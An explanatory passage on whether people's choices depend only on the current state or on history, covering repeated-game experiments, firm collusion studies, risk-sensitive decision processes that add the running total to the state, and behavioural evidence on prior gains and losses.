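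Monroe and colleagues think that earlier moves help by revealing what kind of player is choosing. The gain is largest for weak players, whose moves are less consistent, and other researchers have identified individual players from just a few games. This would be the pooling problem again, with each player choosing from the position alone. But 31 positions should reveal more about a player's lasting style than seven do, and they did not improve the predictions. This suggests that earlier moves reveal something more recent, such as a plan, a threat the player has just noticed or a lapse in concentration. Alternatively, the model, the second smallest that Monroe and colleagues trained, may have been unable to use the longer record.

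Following a plan makes a player's choices depend on history only if the player would not have chosen the same plan on seeing the position for the first time. Chess offers a way to test for this because different orders of moves can lead to exactly the same position. If the same player tends to respond differently depending on the order, even after allowing for the time on the clock, neither the position nor the player's style can explain the difference.

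## Do people play Markovian strategies against each other?

A chess player gains nothing by punishing an opponent for an earlier move, because whatever helps one player hurts the other. In many other games both players can gain by cooperating, so a player may benefit from responding to how the other has behaved.

Economists describe such games using the *payoff-relevant state*, the features of the current situation that affect what the players can do or earn from now on. A *Markovian strategy* uses only those features. This is slightly stricter than a Markovian policy, because the player also ignores the round number unless it affects future payoffs. In a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, every player uses a Markovian strategy, and nobody could do better in any state by switching to another strategy while the others keep theirs. Switching to a history-dependent strategy would not help either,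 because a player whose opponents are all Markovian faces an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal Markovian policy.

Salz and Vespa (2019), in *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, explain that economists assume this equilibrium largely because it makes their models tractable. Games with no fixed end can have many equilibria, and Markovian ones are much easier to calculate. The assumption also rules out threats based on the past. Two firms might keep prices high because each would start a price war if the other undercut it, but a Markovian firm cannot respond to undercutting that leaves the state unchanged.

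### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives a player's earnings in cents in one version of the game.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 100 | 30 |
| Player defects | 125 | 60 |

Suppose a game has a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round, so it lasts four rounds on average. Nothing that affects payoffs changes between rounds, so the game has only one state and a Markovian player ignores what the partner did before. Against a Markovian partner, defecting earns 25 or 30 cents more than cooperating in every round and doesn't reduce later earnings. The only Markov perfect equilibrium is therefore for both players to defect every time, although each would earn 40 cents more per round if both cooperated.

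History-dependent strategies can sustain cooperation. A player using *grim trigger* cooperates until someone defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Against this player, cooperating throughout earns 400 cents on average, while defecting from the start earns 125 + 3 × 60 = 305. A player using *tit-for-tat*, a more forgiving strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous choice.

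It is hard to tell which strategy someone is using, because a strategy includes responses to events that may never happen. A common method, which Dal Bó and Fréchette described in 2011, starts with a list of candidate strategies. The analyst works out what each would have prescribed in every round, given the partner's actual choices, and assumes that people follow their strategy with probability β in each round. The probability of one person's record is then

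Σ pₛ × β^(matches with s) × (1 − β)^(mismatches with s)

where pₛ is the share of people using strategy s. The estimates are the shares and the value of β that make everyone's records most probable.

Suppose a partner defects only in round two of five, and the player defects only in round three. Tit-for-tat matches all five of the player's choices, always cooperating matches four, the grim trigger three and always defecting one. If β, the probability that a player makes the choice their strategy prescribes in each round, is 0.9, the player's choices have a probability of 0.59 under tit-for-tat but only 0.07 under always cooperating. If neither person had defected, tit-for-tat, the grim trigger and always cooperating would fit equally well. The method also cannot find a strategy that is missing from the list of candidates.

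Vespa and Wilson (2017), in *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, report that Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2014 survey of repeated prisoner's dilemmas found that always defecting, the grim trigger and tit-for-tat account for most of the data. Of these, only always defecting is Markovian. In Vespa and Wilson's own experiment, about two thirds of the estimated strategies aimed at cooperation when the payoffs were those in the table. When the same people played a version with a much greater temptation to defect, always defecting accounted for nearly 60 per cent.

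*Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games* (Vespa and Wilson, 2019) provides more direct evidence. In this later experiment, 252 students played 15 games each, with a new, randomly chosen partner every time. Some played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the payoffs stayed fixed throughout each game. In the games with lower payoffs, people who had cooperated in the first round did so again 98 per cent of the time if their partner had also cooperated, but only 25 to 31 per cent of the time if the partner had defected. Lasting differences between players cannot explain this gap of about 70 percentage points, because the two had only just met and chose at the same time, so the partner's first choice could not have been a reaction to the player. But the comparison leaves out everyone who defected in the first round, and some of them may have played Markovian strategies.

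A player may defect after a partner defects because they now expect less cooperation, rather than to punish the partner. The payoff-relevant state doesn't include such beliefs about the partner.

### When the players' choices change the state

Vespa and Wilson's 2017 experiment also included a game with two states. The low state had the payoffs in the table above. In the high state, each player earned 200 if both cooperated and 190 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 280 and the other player 130. The game started in the low state, moved to the high state once both players cooperated, and stayed there until both defected.

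The only symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium is to cooperate in the low state and defect in the high one, so the game keeps moving between the two states. Each player then earns an average of about 139 cents per round, compared with 175 if both always cooperate. This design helps identify Markovian players because they have to act differently in the two states, unlike people who always defect.

Vespa and Wilson estimated that slightly more than a fifth of the strategies were the Markovian equilibrium strategy, about 30 per cent were trigger strategies and about a quarter were tit-for-tat. When the state moved at random and the players could not influence it, the equilibrium strategy was to defect in both states, and its estimated share rose to almost 60 per cent. Markovian equilibrium play also became more common when players could still affect the state but their choices no longer affected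 each other's current earnings.

Having more states did not in itself make people more Markovian. Adding small random changes to the payoffs raised the number of states from 2 to 22, but the Markovian equilibrium strategy became, if anything, less common. An earlier version of the paper by Vespa and Wilson reports that the strategy became more common when players could reach more states through their own choices.

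The 2019 experiment compared three rules for setting the state to low or high. The state was fixed for the whole game, or a coin toss decided it in each round after the first, or it depended on the players' choices as before. In half the treatments, the high state offered a stronger temptation to defect. Always defecting was the only Markov perfect equilibrium in all six treatments, but cooperation was common even in the last five games.

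| What determines the state | Cooperation, weaker temptation | Cooperation, stronger temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for the whole game | 60% | 35% |
| Coin toss | 56% | 38% |
| Players' choices | 63% | 61% |

The stronger temptation made little difference when defecting could also send the players back to the low state. History-dependent strategies can sustain full cooperation in that treatment, but not in the other two with the stronger temptation.

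Vespa and Wilson also counted how many choices in the first five rounds each kind of strategy matched. On average, a trigger strategy matched 81 per cent, always defecting matched 48 per cent, and the best-fitting Markovian strategy in each treatment matched 62 per cent. This comparison favours the trigger strategy, because a player's own first defection sets off the trigger, so even someone who always defects matches it in at least four of the five rounds. How people reacted to their partners is better evidence. When players' choices determined the state and both players had cooperated in the first round, people who cooperated again in the second round cooperated in the third 96 to 97 per cent of the time if their partner had also cooperated in the second, but only 17 to 24 per cent of the time if their partner had defected.

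Players who respond to history can still end up making the same choices as Markovian players. Players defected in about 72 per cent of fifth-round choices when the temptation was stronger and they could not influence the state. An analyst who saw only those choices might conclude that most people were following the Markovian equilibrium, even though many had begun by cooperating and stopped after a defection.

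Experience with earlier partners also affected cooperation. When the state was fixed, a game in the low state was the same whether the high state offered a weak or a strong temptation. In the last five games, people cooperated 64 per cent of the time in the low state if the high state's temptation was weak and 46 per cent if it was strong. There was no such gap in the first game. People who happened to have played more games in the high state also cooperated less in later low-state games (p = 0.036). A state that fully predicted their choices would have to include their experience in games with other people.

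### Shared resources and public investment

Markovian strategies describe behaviour better in some games where people manage a common stock. In a fishery, for example, each person decides how much to catch, and the fish that remain reproduce. Vespa (2020), in *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, found that people had difficulty cooperating in such a game, even though history-dependent strategies could have sustained cooperation. The most common behaviour fitted equilibrium Markovian strategies even when the incentives to cooperate were large, although these strategies became less popular as the incentives grew.

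In *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) studied public investment with 129 students in groups of three or five. Each round, every member received 20 units in the three-person groups or 16 in the five-person groups, and divided them between private earnings and a shared stock. The stock carried over between rounds and paid each member 4 times its square root each round. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.75. In half the sessions, members could also withdraw units from the stock and keep them.

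The payoff-relevant state is the size of the stock, y. One more unit raises each person's payment by about 2/√y per round. If nobody can withdraw the unit, it pays out for four rounds on average, so it is worth 8/√y to the person who contributes it. That exceeds the cost of 1 until the stock reaches 64. If withdrawals are allowed, Markovian players take the unit out in the next round, and in a group of three the contributor gets a third of it back. The unit is then worth 2/√y + 0.75/3, which falls to 1 when the stock is about 7. A group of three would do best with a stock of 576, because all three members benefit from every unit.

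| Group size | Withdrawals | Markov perfect equilibrium | Median observed stock | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Allowed | 7 | 16 | 576 |
| 5 | Allowed | 6 | 26 | 800 |
| 3 | Not allowed | 44 | 306 | 576 |
| 5 | Not allowed | 42 | 350 | 800 |

These stocks, measured after about ten rounds, allow a clear test because the Markovian equilibrium and the best history-dependent equilibrium lead to opposite predictions about the effect of allowing withdrawals. If players can threaten to drain the stock whenever someone fails to contribute, allowing withdrawals should help them build a large one. But groups that could withdraw units ended up with far smaller stocks, as the Markovian equilibrium predicts.

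The Markovian equilibrium did not predict the amounts as well. Without withdrawals, the stocks were seven to eight times as large as predicted. Battaglini and colleagues also found that people invested more after rounds in which their group had invested more, even with the current stock held fixed. This suggests that they were rewarding and punishing each other, but the evidence is not decisive. Investment tended to fall during the game, and the regression has no term for the round, so the decline could explain some of the effect. The group average also appears to include each person's own last investment, so some of the effect could come from people repeating what they did before.

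Battaglini and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 54 other participants, who played a series of one-round games. Their payoffs included what the stock would have been worth in later rounds if everyone had followed the Markovian equilibrium. People who expect Markovian play should invest the same amount in this game as in the full one, but in the one-round game they cannot reward or punish anyone later. The researchers tested eight starting stocks with each group size. Investment was significantly higher in the full game in 5 of the 16 comparisons and not significantly different in the other 11. Some of the gap could have arisen because players in the full game had to work out the value of future rounds themselves. The results suggest that people responded mostly to the stock but also somewhat to the history of play.

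The difference from the prisoner's dilemma may arise because punishment is harder here. A player cannot withhold investment from one person without hurting the whole group, and what counts as a defection is less obvious when there are many possible investments. Battaglini and colleagues mention that, in an earlier version of Vespa's study, cooperation seemed feasible when people had two actions but not when they had three.

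### What if an analyst wrongly assumes Markovian play?

Economists use records of firms' decisions to estimate costs and the strength of competition, and then to predict what would happen if conditions changed. If the firms are colluding, assuming a Markov perfect equilibrium could distort both the estimates and the predictions. Salz and Vespa measured these errors in a laboratory market where they knew the correct values.

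About 250 students played as firms in two-firm markets. A firm earned 2A in a round when it was alone in the market. When both firms were in, each chose a low or high quantity. A high quantity raised the firm's own profit by A and lowered its rival's by B. B was always 0.60, while A was 0.05, 0.25 or 0.40, so both firms earned more if both chose low than if both chose high. Each firm then decided whether to be in the market in the next round. Leaving brought a random payment between 0 and 1, and entering cost a fixed fee C of 0.15 plus a random amount between 0 and 1.

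The payoff-relevant state was which firms were in the market and the payment or fee each firm had just been offered. In the Markov perfect equilibrium, both firms always choose the high quantity. Salz and Vespa estimated A, B and C on this assumption, using only the decisions to enter and leave. For comparison, they ran treatments in which collusion was impossible because the firms had no choice of quantity and received the profits from both choosing high.

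If two firms always collude, each earns A when both are in the market, so a rival's presence reduces a firm's profit by only A. An analyst who assumes high quantities will mistake this reduction for B. If A is 0.25, the analyst would estimate B as 0.25 instead of 0.60. In simulations, the estimates of A and C remained accurate. While the collusion lasts, the firms' decisions to enter and leave depend only on the current state, so testing those decisions for the Markov property would not detect the collusion.

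| True A | Estimate of B, collusion possible | Estimate of B, collusion impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The possibility of collusion lowered the estimate of B by 0.11 to 0.14, and the difference was statistically significant for the two smaller values of A. But even when collusion was impossible, the estimates of B were about a third of the true value. The estimates of C were about three times the true value in every treatment.

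Salz and Vespa attribute much of this error to *inertia*, meaning that firms stayed in the market, or out of it, more often than the equilibrium predicts. With A = 0.05 and no possibility of collusion, a firm that was alone in the market stayed 71 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 46 per cent. A Markovian player who dislikes change would behave in the same way, because the state already includes whether the firm is in the market. The larger error therefore seems to come from assuming that people play the equilibrium accurately, rather than from assuming that they ignore the past.

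The predictions for new conditions were often poor, but collusion was usually not the main reason. When Salz and Vespa used the estimates from A = 0.40 to predict what a firm would be worth with A = 0.25, the average error was 38 per cent if collusion was possible and 41 per cent if it was not. Predictions based on A = 0.05 were wrong by more than 300 per cent, because the scaled-up estimates implied that firms would never leave the market. To isolate the effect of collusion, they carried over only the estimate of B and took the other two estimates from the market they were predicting. The error was then at most 24 per cent, and the possibility of collusion added at most 15 percentage points.

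The Markovian equilibrium's predictions about direction were much more accurate. All 60 comparisons of how often firms were in the market went in the predicted direction, and 50 were significant at the 5 per cent level. This is not evidence that the players used Markovian strategies, since the collusive equilibrium leads to several of the same predictions.

Collusion caused little bias, mainly because it rarely lasted. In the two treatments where an equilibrium could sustain it, about half of the players chose the low quantity in the first round, but only slightly more than a quarter had a partner who did the same. Successful collusion made up about 12 per cent of all quantity choices, and once it failed, people mostly went back to high quantities. But the players could not talk to each other, and Salz and Vespa note that successful cartels usually depend on communication or payments between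 firms. The bias could be much larger in a market where firms have secretly agreed to collude.

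## Can a larger state make risk-sensitive choices Markovian?

If a player cares only about average earnings and all opponents are Markovian, the player gains nothing by responding to the past. People who also care about risk can have a good reason to respond to it, even when playing alone in an ordinary MDP, because their past earnings affect how much a loss would hurt.

Economists usually describe attitudes to risk with a *utility function* U, which gives the value of each possible return to the person. The person then chooses the policy that maximises

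E[U(return)] = E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

where H is the number of steps in the episode. U applies once, to the total, and not to each reward separately. If U is a straight line, the person is risk-neutral and simply maximises the expected return. If U flattens out as the return grows, the person is risk-averse, and if it gets steeper, they are risk-seeking. When nothing is left to chance, U makes no difference, as Lazzati and Metelli prove, because any increasing U favours the plan with the highest return.

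### The same gamble with and without money in hand

Suppose Ines is playing a game for money, and her last choice is between 50 euros for sure and a 50% chance of 150 euros. Lazzati and Metelli use these amounts to explain why most people would choose differently if they already had 1,000 euros. The calculation below assumes that Ines's utility function is U(x) = √x.

| Already won | 50 euros for sure | Half chance of 150 euros | Better choice |
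|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √50 = 7.07 | ½√0 + ½√150 = 6.12 | Sure amount |
| 1,000 | √1,050 = 32.40 | ½√1,000 + ½√1,150 = 32.77 | Gamble |

The options and the time step are the same in both rows, so if the state is only "last choice of the game", Ines's best policy depends on history. Both options have a utility of 7.5 when she has 6.25 euros, and she should switch to the gamble once she has more than that.

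With nothing in hand, she values the gamble as much as a sure 37.50 euros, half of its average payoff of 75. With 1,000 euros in hand, she values it as much as a sure 73.69 euros, so she is almost risk-neutral.

Other utility functions can reverse the pattern. If Ines needs 100 euros for a train ticket and cares about nothing else, she should gamble when she has nothing, because the sure 50 euros would leave her short. With 60 euros in hand, she should take the sure amount.

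### Two exceptions

For two kinds of utility function, the past makes no difference. Let y be what Ines has already won and Z what she has yet to win. If her utility is linear, with b greater than zero, then

E[a + b(y + Z)] = a + by + bE[Z]

and y adds the same amount to every option. If it is exponential, then

E[−exp(−λ(y + Z))] = exp(−λy) × E[−exp(−λZ)]

and y multiplies every option's value by the same positive number. Neither changes the ranking of the options. With λ = 0.01, for example, the gamble is worth 49.17 euros to Ines whether she has won nothing or 1,000 euros, so she always takes the sure 50. She is risk-averse and Markovian.

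These are the only exceptions that hold for every gamble. The usual measure of local risk aversion is −U″/U′, where U′ is the slope of the utility function and U″ is the rate at which the slope changes. For √x it equals 1/(2x), which falls as Ines gets richer. It is zero for a linear function and λ for the exponential one, and no other kind of function keeps it constant. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove a matching result about computation. In problems with a fixed end and no discounting, linear and exponential utilities are the only ones that step-by-step calculation on the original state can always optimise exactly. Keeping track of the whole distribution of future returns, instead of one number per state, does not add any others. (It is easier to evaluate a given policy than to find the best one. The same kind of calculation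 gives the variance of a policy's return, for instance.)

With exponential utility, the best action can still depend on the time step. If later rewards count for less, the amounts at stake shrink over time, and Ines should behave more and more like a risk-neutral person. Her best policy may therefore keep changing in a game with no end. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, study when such policies eventually stop changing.

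A casino example from Bäuerle and Rieder (2014), in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, shows how these differences would appear in a record of choices. Before each of several games, a gambler decides how much to bet, then wins or loses that amount. If the chance of winning is 60 per cent, their formulas imply that a gambler with utility √x should bet 38 per cent of their capital every time. Starting with 100 euros, this gambler bets 38 euros, then 53 after a win or 24 after a loss. An analyst who recorded only the stakes and results would see larger bets after wins, unless they also recorded capital and saw that the gambler always bets the same share of it. A gambler with exponential utility and λ = 0.01 bets about 20 euros in every game, provided they can borrow when they run short.

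### Adding the running total to the state

Bäuerle and Rieder make three changes to the general problem to turn it into an ordinary MDP, using an idea they credit to work by Kreps in 1977.

1. The new state is the pair (s, y), where s is the original state and y is the running total.
2. After a reward of r, the total becomes y + r, and s changes as before.
3. The person receives nothing during the episode and U(y) at the end.

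The best policy then comes from working backwards, as with Ines's dinners. Let Vₙ(s, y) be the highest expected utility that she can reach with n steps left. Then

V₀(s, y) = U(y)

Vₙ(s, y) = max over actions of E[Vₙ₋₁(s′, y + r)]

where s′ is the next state. For the last choice in Ines's game, the second line gives 7.07 if she has won nothing and 32.77 if she has won 1,000 euros, as in the table. If a coin toss earlier in the game decides which of the two it is, the value of the game before the toss is the average, 19.92.

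This problem is an MDP with the larger state. The current pair and the action determine the probabilities of the next pair, the only payment depends on the final pair, and the goal is to maximise an expected sum. The theorem that some Markovian policy is optimal therefore applies to the larger state. The decision-maker faces the same problem after any two histories that lead to the same state with the same total and the same number of steps left.

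*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with a fixed end and no discounting, the method can handle expected utility for utility functions of any shape. These include goals such as reaching a threshold or landing close to a target. In the paper, the total can also start from an amount other than zero. This matters if Ines thinks about her savings as well as her winnings, because someone who arrives with 1,000 euros in the bank may then treat the first gamble as in the table's second row.

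The running total is also enough for some goals that are not expected utilities. Applying the theorem from *Markovian Policy* to the larger state shows that every history-dependent policy has a Markovian counterpart with the same distribution of final totals. Remembering more than the total therefore doesn't help anyone who cares only about that distribution. Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* for a family of goals that weight good and bad outcomes differently. One is *conditional value at risk*, the average return in the worst cases, such as the worst 10 per cent.

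If later rewards count for less, the person also needs to know how much the next reward will count. *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) summarises Bäuerle and Rieder's result that the best choice in this case depends only on the current state, the accumulated wealth and the accumulated discount. If the discount rate is constant, the time step determines the accumulated discount, so a Markovian policy that can use the time step needs only accumulated wealth added to the state. For power and logarithmic utilities, Bäuerle and Rieder combine the two extra numbers into one by dividing accumulated wealth by the current discount factor.

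### How many totals are there?

Adding the running total to the state can greatly increase the number of states. If each of 20 rounds pays either nothing or 50 euros, there are only 21 possible totals. But if the prize starts at one cent and doubles every round, each of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of wins and losses has its own total, so the total identifies the whole history. Lazzati and Metelli note that the number of possible totals generally grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

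Rounding the rewards keeps the number down. If 20 rewards lie between 0 and 100 euros and we round each one up to a whole euro, there are at most 2,001 totals, and the rounded total is less than 20 euros too high. Bastani and colleagues prove that the best policy for the rounded problem comes close to the best policy for the original one. To keep the error in the total below a chosen limit, they divide that limit by the number of steps and round to multiples of the result. (Their theorem gives the maximum loss as a single rounding step. That seems too low, because rounding errors can add up over an episode, but their advice on choosing the step allows for this.)

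Rounding the total in a record of choices can make the choices appear to depend on history, as other coarse groupings do. For example, a group from 0 to 10 euros would hide Ines's switch at 6.25 euros.

Problems with no fixed end are harder. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, explain that existing methods usually use a continuous larger state, so they have to divide it into steps or approximate the values. The method fails altogether for some goals. In an example from Ávila Pires and colleagues, a person can take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait and decide again later. Later rewards count for less, but the person only wants a return greater than zero, so waiting once more never does any harm. A step-by-step calculation can therefore lead the person to wait every time and end up with nothing.

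### Making do with the original state

Ines loses very little by ignoring her winnings. Before the coin toss, planning always to take the sure amount has an expected utility of 19.74, planning always to gamble has 19.45, and choosing at random falls in between. The best policy that uses her total reaches 19.92. Utilities of 19.74 and 19.92 are equivalent to sure payments of about 390 and 397 euros, a difference of about 7 euros.

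The loss can be much larger. Lazzati and Metelli construct a problem in which a person reaches the final choice with a total of either 0 or 1, with even odds, and can then take 0.5 for sure or a 65 per cent chance of 1. Utility rises from 0 to 2.5 as the total goes from 0 to 0.5, then only to 2.7 at a total of 1.5, and then to 3.99 at a total of 2. Someone with nothing should therefore take the sure amount, and someone with 1 should gamble. Every policy that ignores the total has an expected utility of 2.60, while the policy that uses it reaches 3.00, on a scale from 0 to 4.

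(Lazzati and Metelli give the difference as 0.5, but the equation they use to set the utilities has no real solution. The values they print give a difference of 0.40, and adjusting the utilities can bring it as close to 0.5 as one likes.)

People who cannot use the running total may do better by varying their choices. In another of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, a person chooses twice between 0.5 for sure and a one-third chance of 1. Totals of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 have utilities of 0.15, 0.2, 1.8 and 2. Taking the sure amount twice gives an expected utility of 0.20 and gambling twice gives 0.31, but doing each once gives 0.70, because that is the only way to reach 1.5. Someone who must follow the same rule both times does best by gambling with a probability of 56 per cent, which gives 0.48. (The paper reports lower values for the last two policies because of an arithmetic error, but their order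 is the same.) Using the running total would not improve on 0.70, so the person needs to know only the time step. Choices that look random or change over time can therefore be a sensible response to risk.

### Valuing risk one step at a time

Another approach keeps policies Markovian without enlarging the state. Instead of applying a utility function to the total, the person applies a *risk measure* ρ at every step. ρ converts an uncertain amount into a sure amount that the person considers equally good. The value of a state is then

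V(s) = max over actions of ρ(r + V(s′))

Past rewards do not appear in this equation, so they cannot affect the choice. In *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) prove that Markovian optimal policies exist for a broad class of risk measures, and that when the problem has no end, the policy need not depend on the time step. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) uses a similar equation to derive learning algorithms.

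However, this approach describes different preferences. Suppose Ines plays two rounds, choosing each time between 30 euros for sure and a 50% chance of 150, and judges an uncertain amount by the average of its worst half. If she gambles twice, her total is 0 with probability 0.25, 150 with probability 0.5 and 300 with probability 0.25. The worst half is made up equally of 0 and 150, so its average is 75. If she judges each round separately, the worst half of each gamble is 0.

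| Plan | Value if she judges the total | Value if she judges each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sure amount twice | 60 | 60 |
| Gamble twice | 75 | 0 |

She gambles in the first case, because a win in one round can make up for a loss in the other, but never in the second. She would also value the same set of totals at 75 if one draw decided the result and at 0 if she learned it in two stages. Some people may feel this way, and Bäuerle and Glauner point out that economists already use models in which people evaluate the future step by step. They also show that the approach amounts to planning for the worst among a range of possible probabilities. Here, Ines acts as if the chance of a bad result could be up to twice the stated one, so she treats a 50% chance of losing as a certainty.

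With exponential utility, a person makes the same choices whether they evaluate the total reward or each step in turn. Earlier winnings cancel out, so the person needs only the certainty equivalent of the future rewards after each step.

We would also expect Markovian choices from a person who has exponential utility or who judges risk one step at a time, so such choices don't prove that someone is indifferent to risk.

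### What a reward on the original state cannot express

If Ines's utility is U(x) = √x, we can't avoid the larger state by building her dislike of risk into the reward function. Gaining 50 euros adds 7.07 to her utility when she has nothing and 0.78 when she has 1,000 euros, but a reward that depends only on the current state and action has to be the same in both cases.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version for problems that never end and have a discount factor of at least 0.5. If two Markovian reward functions rank all sequences of states and actions the same way, then the return from one is the return from the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Therefore, no new Markovian reward can turn the return into its square root, its logarithm or an exponential function of it.

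The exponential case is consistent with the earlier result that a person with exponential utility does not need to remember past rewards. That result concerned only which policy is best, whereas the theorem concerns the ranking of all sequences. If a policy always takes the same action in the same state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other makes the policy best. Such a reward reproduces what Ines does in this game, but it does not describe how she would rank the alternatives or what she would do in another game.

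The theorem also covers sequences that could never occur in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached in only one way. In these environments the state already determines the running total, so a suitable reward exists, but it may stop working if the environment changes.

A similar problem arises when a person cares about how their choices combine. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives an example with two states and two actions in each, where every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal makes the fourth optimal too. The paper also provides an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment or shows that none exists.

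Adding the running total y to the state removes the difficulty with Ines's utility. We can define the reward at each step as U(y + r) − U(y), where r is the original reward, and these new rewards add up to U(final total) − U(starting total). The 50 euros can then be worth 7.07 in one case and 0.78 in the other, because the two totals belong to different states. However, this requires knowing the original rewards, which an analyst trying to infer them from Ines's choices doesn't know.

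### What the running total leaves out

The running total is enough as the state only if the person cares about nothing else. Suppose Ines has 500 euros. She may have built up to that steadily, or she may have had 1,000 euros an hour ago and lost half. If she measures her success against the most she has ever had, she is at her peak in the first case and 500 euros below it in the second, and she may choose differently. The state then has to include her highest total so far as well as her current one.

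If a person wants several things at once, the state may need to include several totals. Skalse and Abate describe a person who receives two kinds of reward and wants to maximize the smaller total. If each action adds to only one total, the best choice depends on which total is smaller. Ávila Pires and colleagues use a list of totals to model the regulation of bodily needs.

Bäuerle and Rieder mention that Kreps let utility depend on the complete history and condensed that history into a summary. For the summary to be part of a state, its next value must depend only on its current value, the rest of the current state and what happens in the next step. The highest total so far meets this condition if the state also includes the current total. So does a reference point that moves a tenth of the way towards the current total after every round. The number of losses in the last ten rounds does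 not, because updating it requires knowing whether the round that drops out of the count was a loss. The state would have to record whether each of the ten rounds was a loss.

An analyst can check whether the running total is enough by comparing rounds in which a person has the same state, total and number of steps left but earned the money in a different order. If the order helps predict the next choice, and the causes of spurious memory described earlier cannot explain this, the person is not simply maximising the expected utility of the total.

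## Do earlier gains and losses change people's risky choices?

If people maximise the expected utility of their total winnings, past gains and losses should affect their choices only by changing that total. To test this, researchers have to find out whether the total affects choices at all, and then whether people with the same total choose differently because they reached it in different ways. Most studies address only the first question.

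### A survey of fifteen people

Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab how they would play a game with five steps and four levels (Low, Medium, High and Top). Players start at Medium and choose one of three actions at each step.

| Action | Pay at Low, Medium, High and Top (euros) | Effect on level |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0, 30, 100, 500 | None |
| Climb | Nothing at any level | One level up with probability 1/3 |
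| Take double | 0, 60, 200, 1,000 | One level down with probability 1/5 |

The participants knew all the rules. In each of 33 questions, they saw a level, a step and a running total, and chose an action. Nine of the questions, for example, were about the Medium level on the fourth step, with totals from 0 to 400 euros. Ten of the 15 participants had history-dependent policies, meaning that at some level and step, their action changed with the total.

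Lazzati and Metelli also measured how well different utility functions fit the answers:

misfit = (best possible expected utility − expected utility of the participant's policy) / best possible expected utility

A misfit of zero means a person with this utility function could not have done better. The researchers tried three functions on everyone, and a fourth estimated separately for each person from eight questions about single gambles. Participants had to say, for example, what chance of winning 5,000 euros would be as good as 30 euros for sure.

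| Utility function | Average misfit | Range across participants |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (risk-neutral) | 28% | 1–62% |
| Square root (risk-averse) | 13% | 1–30% |
| Square (risk-seeking) | 45% | 1–91% |
| Estimated for each person | 22% | 0–76% |

Working backwards through the game shows that the same action is best under the square-root and risk-neutral functions in all 33 questions. Under both, a player at Top should always take double. A player at Medium or High should climb on the first three steps, and on the fourth should climb from High but take double at Medium. Lazzati and Metelli take the low figure for the square root as a sign that it describes people better than the risk-neutral model does, but the gap between 28 and 13 per cent comes entirely from how the measure scores departures from the same policy. Someone who gets 72 euros when 100 were available loses 28 per cent of the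 money, 15 per cent of its square root and 48 per cent of its square. These figures are close to the averages in the table.

The same calculation shows that, at least in this game, someone with a square-root utility function has no reason to change actions as their total grows. The ten history-dependent participants must have had a different utility function, cared about something besides the total, or made mistakes.

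Mistakes could account for the apparent history dependence, and the survey can't rule this out because nobody answered the same question twice. Thirty of the 33 questions share their level and step with at least one other. If a single changed answer is enough to make a policy history-dependent, a mistake on one question in 28 would make about two thirds of Markovian participants look history-dependent, which is the share that Lazzati and Metelli found. The money was also hypothetical, and stating the total in every question may have suggested that it should matter. In a summary of the paper, Lazzati and Metelli write that behaviour depends on "the full history of past experiences", but the total was the only part of the history that the survey varied.

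### House money and breaking even

In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990), Thaler and Johnson described real-money experiments on the effect of earlier winnings. *Effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking* summarises their findings. People took more risks after a gain, apparently because they saw later losses as giving back some of the casino's money. Thaler and Johnson called this the *house-money effect*. After a loss, people usually took fewer risks, but they became more willing to gamble if a win could cancel the loss, which is the *break-even effect*. For example, someone who is 40 euros down might refuse to toss a coin for 10 euros but accept a gamble that could win back all 40.

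*How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* reports that racetrack gamblers made riskier bets after gains and safer ones after losses. They also liked to break even, but this did not necessarily lead them to choose riskier bets.

None of this shows that the state must include more than the running total. If Ines especially dislikes finishing below zero, her utility function can jump at zero, as it did at the price of a train ticket in the earlier example. Her choices would then depend on her past only through her total.

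### Deal or No Deal

The television game show *Deal or No Deal* provides a harder test because contestants' winnings stay at zero until they accept an offer or reach the end. A contestant picks one of 26 briefcases containing different sums of money, then opens the others in stages. After each stage, a "banker" offers a sure amount to buy the contestant's own briefcase. The contestant's prospects depend only on the prizes still in play and the banker's offers, so someone who maximises expected utility should ignore how earlier risks turned out, even if they have just missed a fortune.

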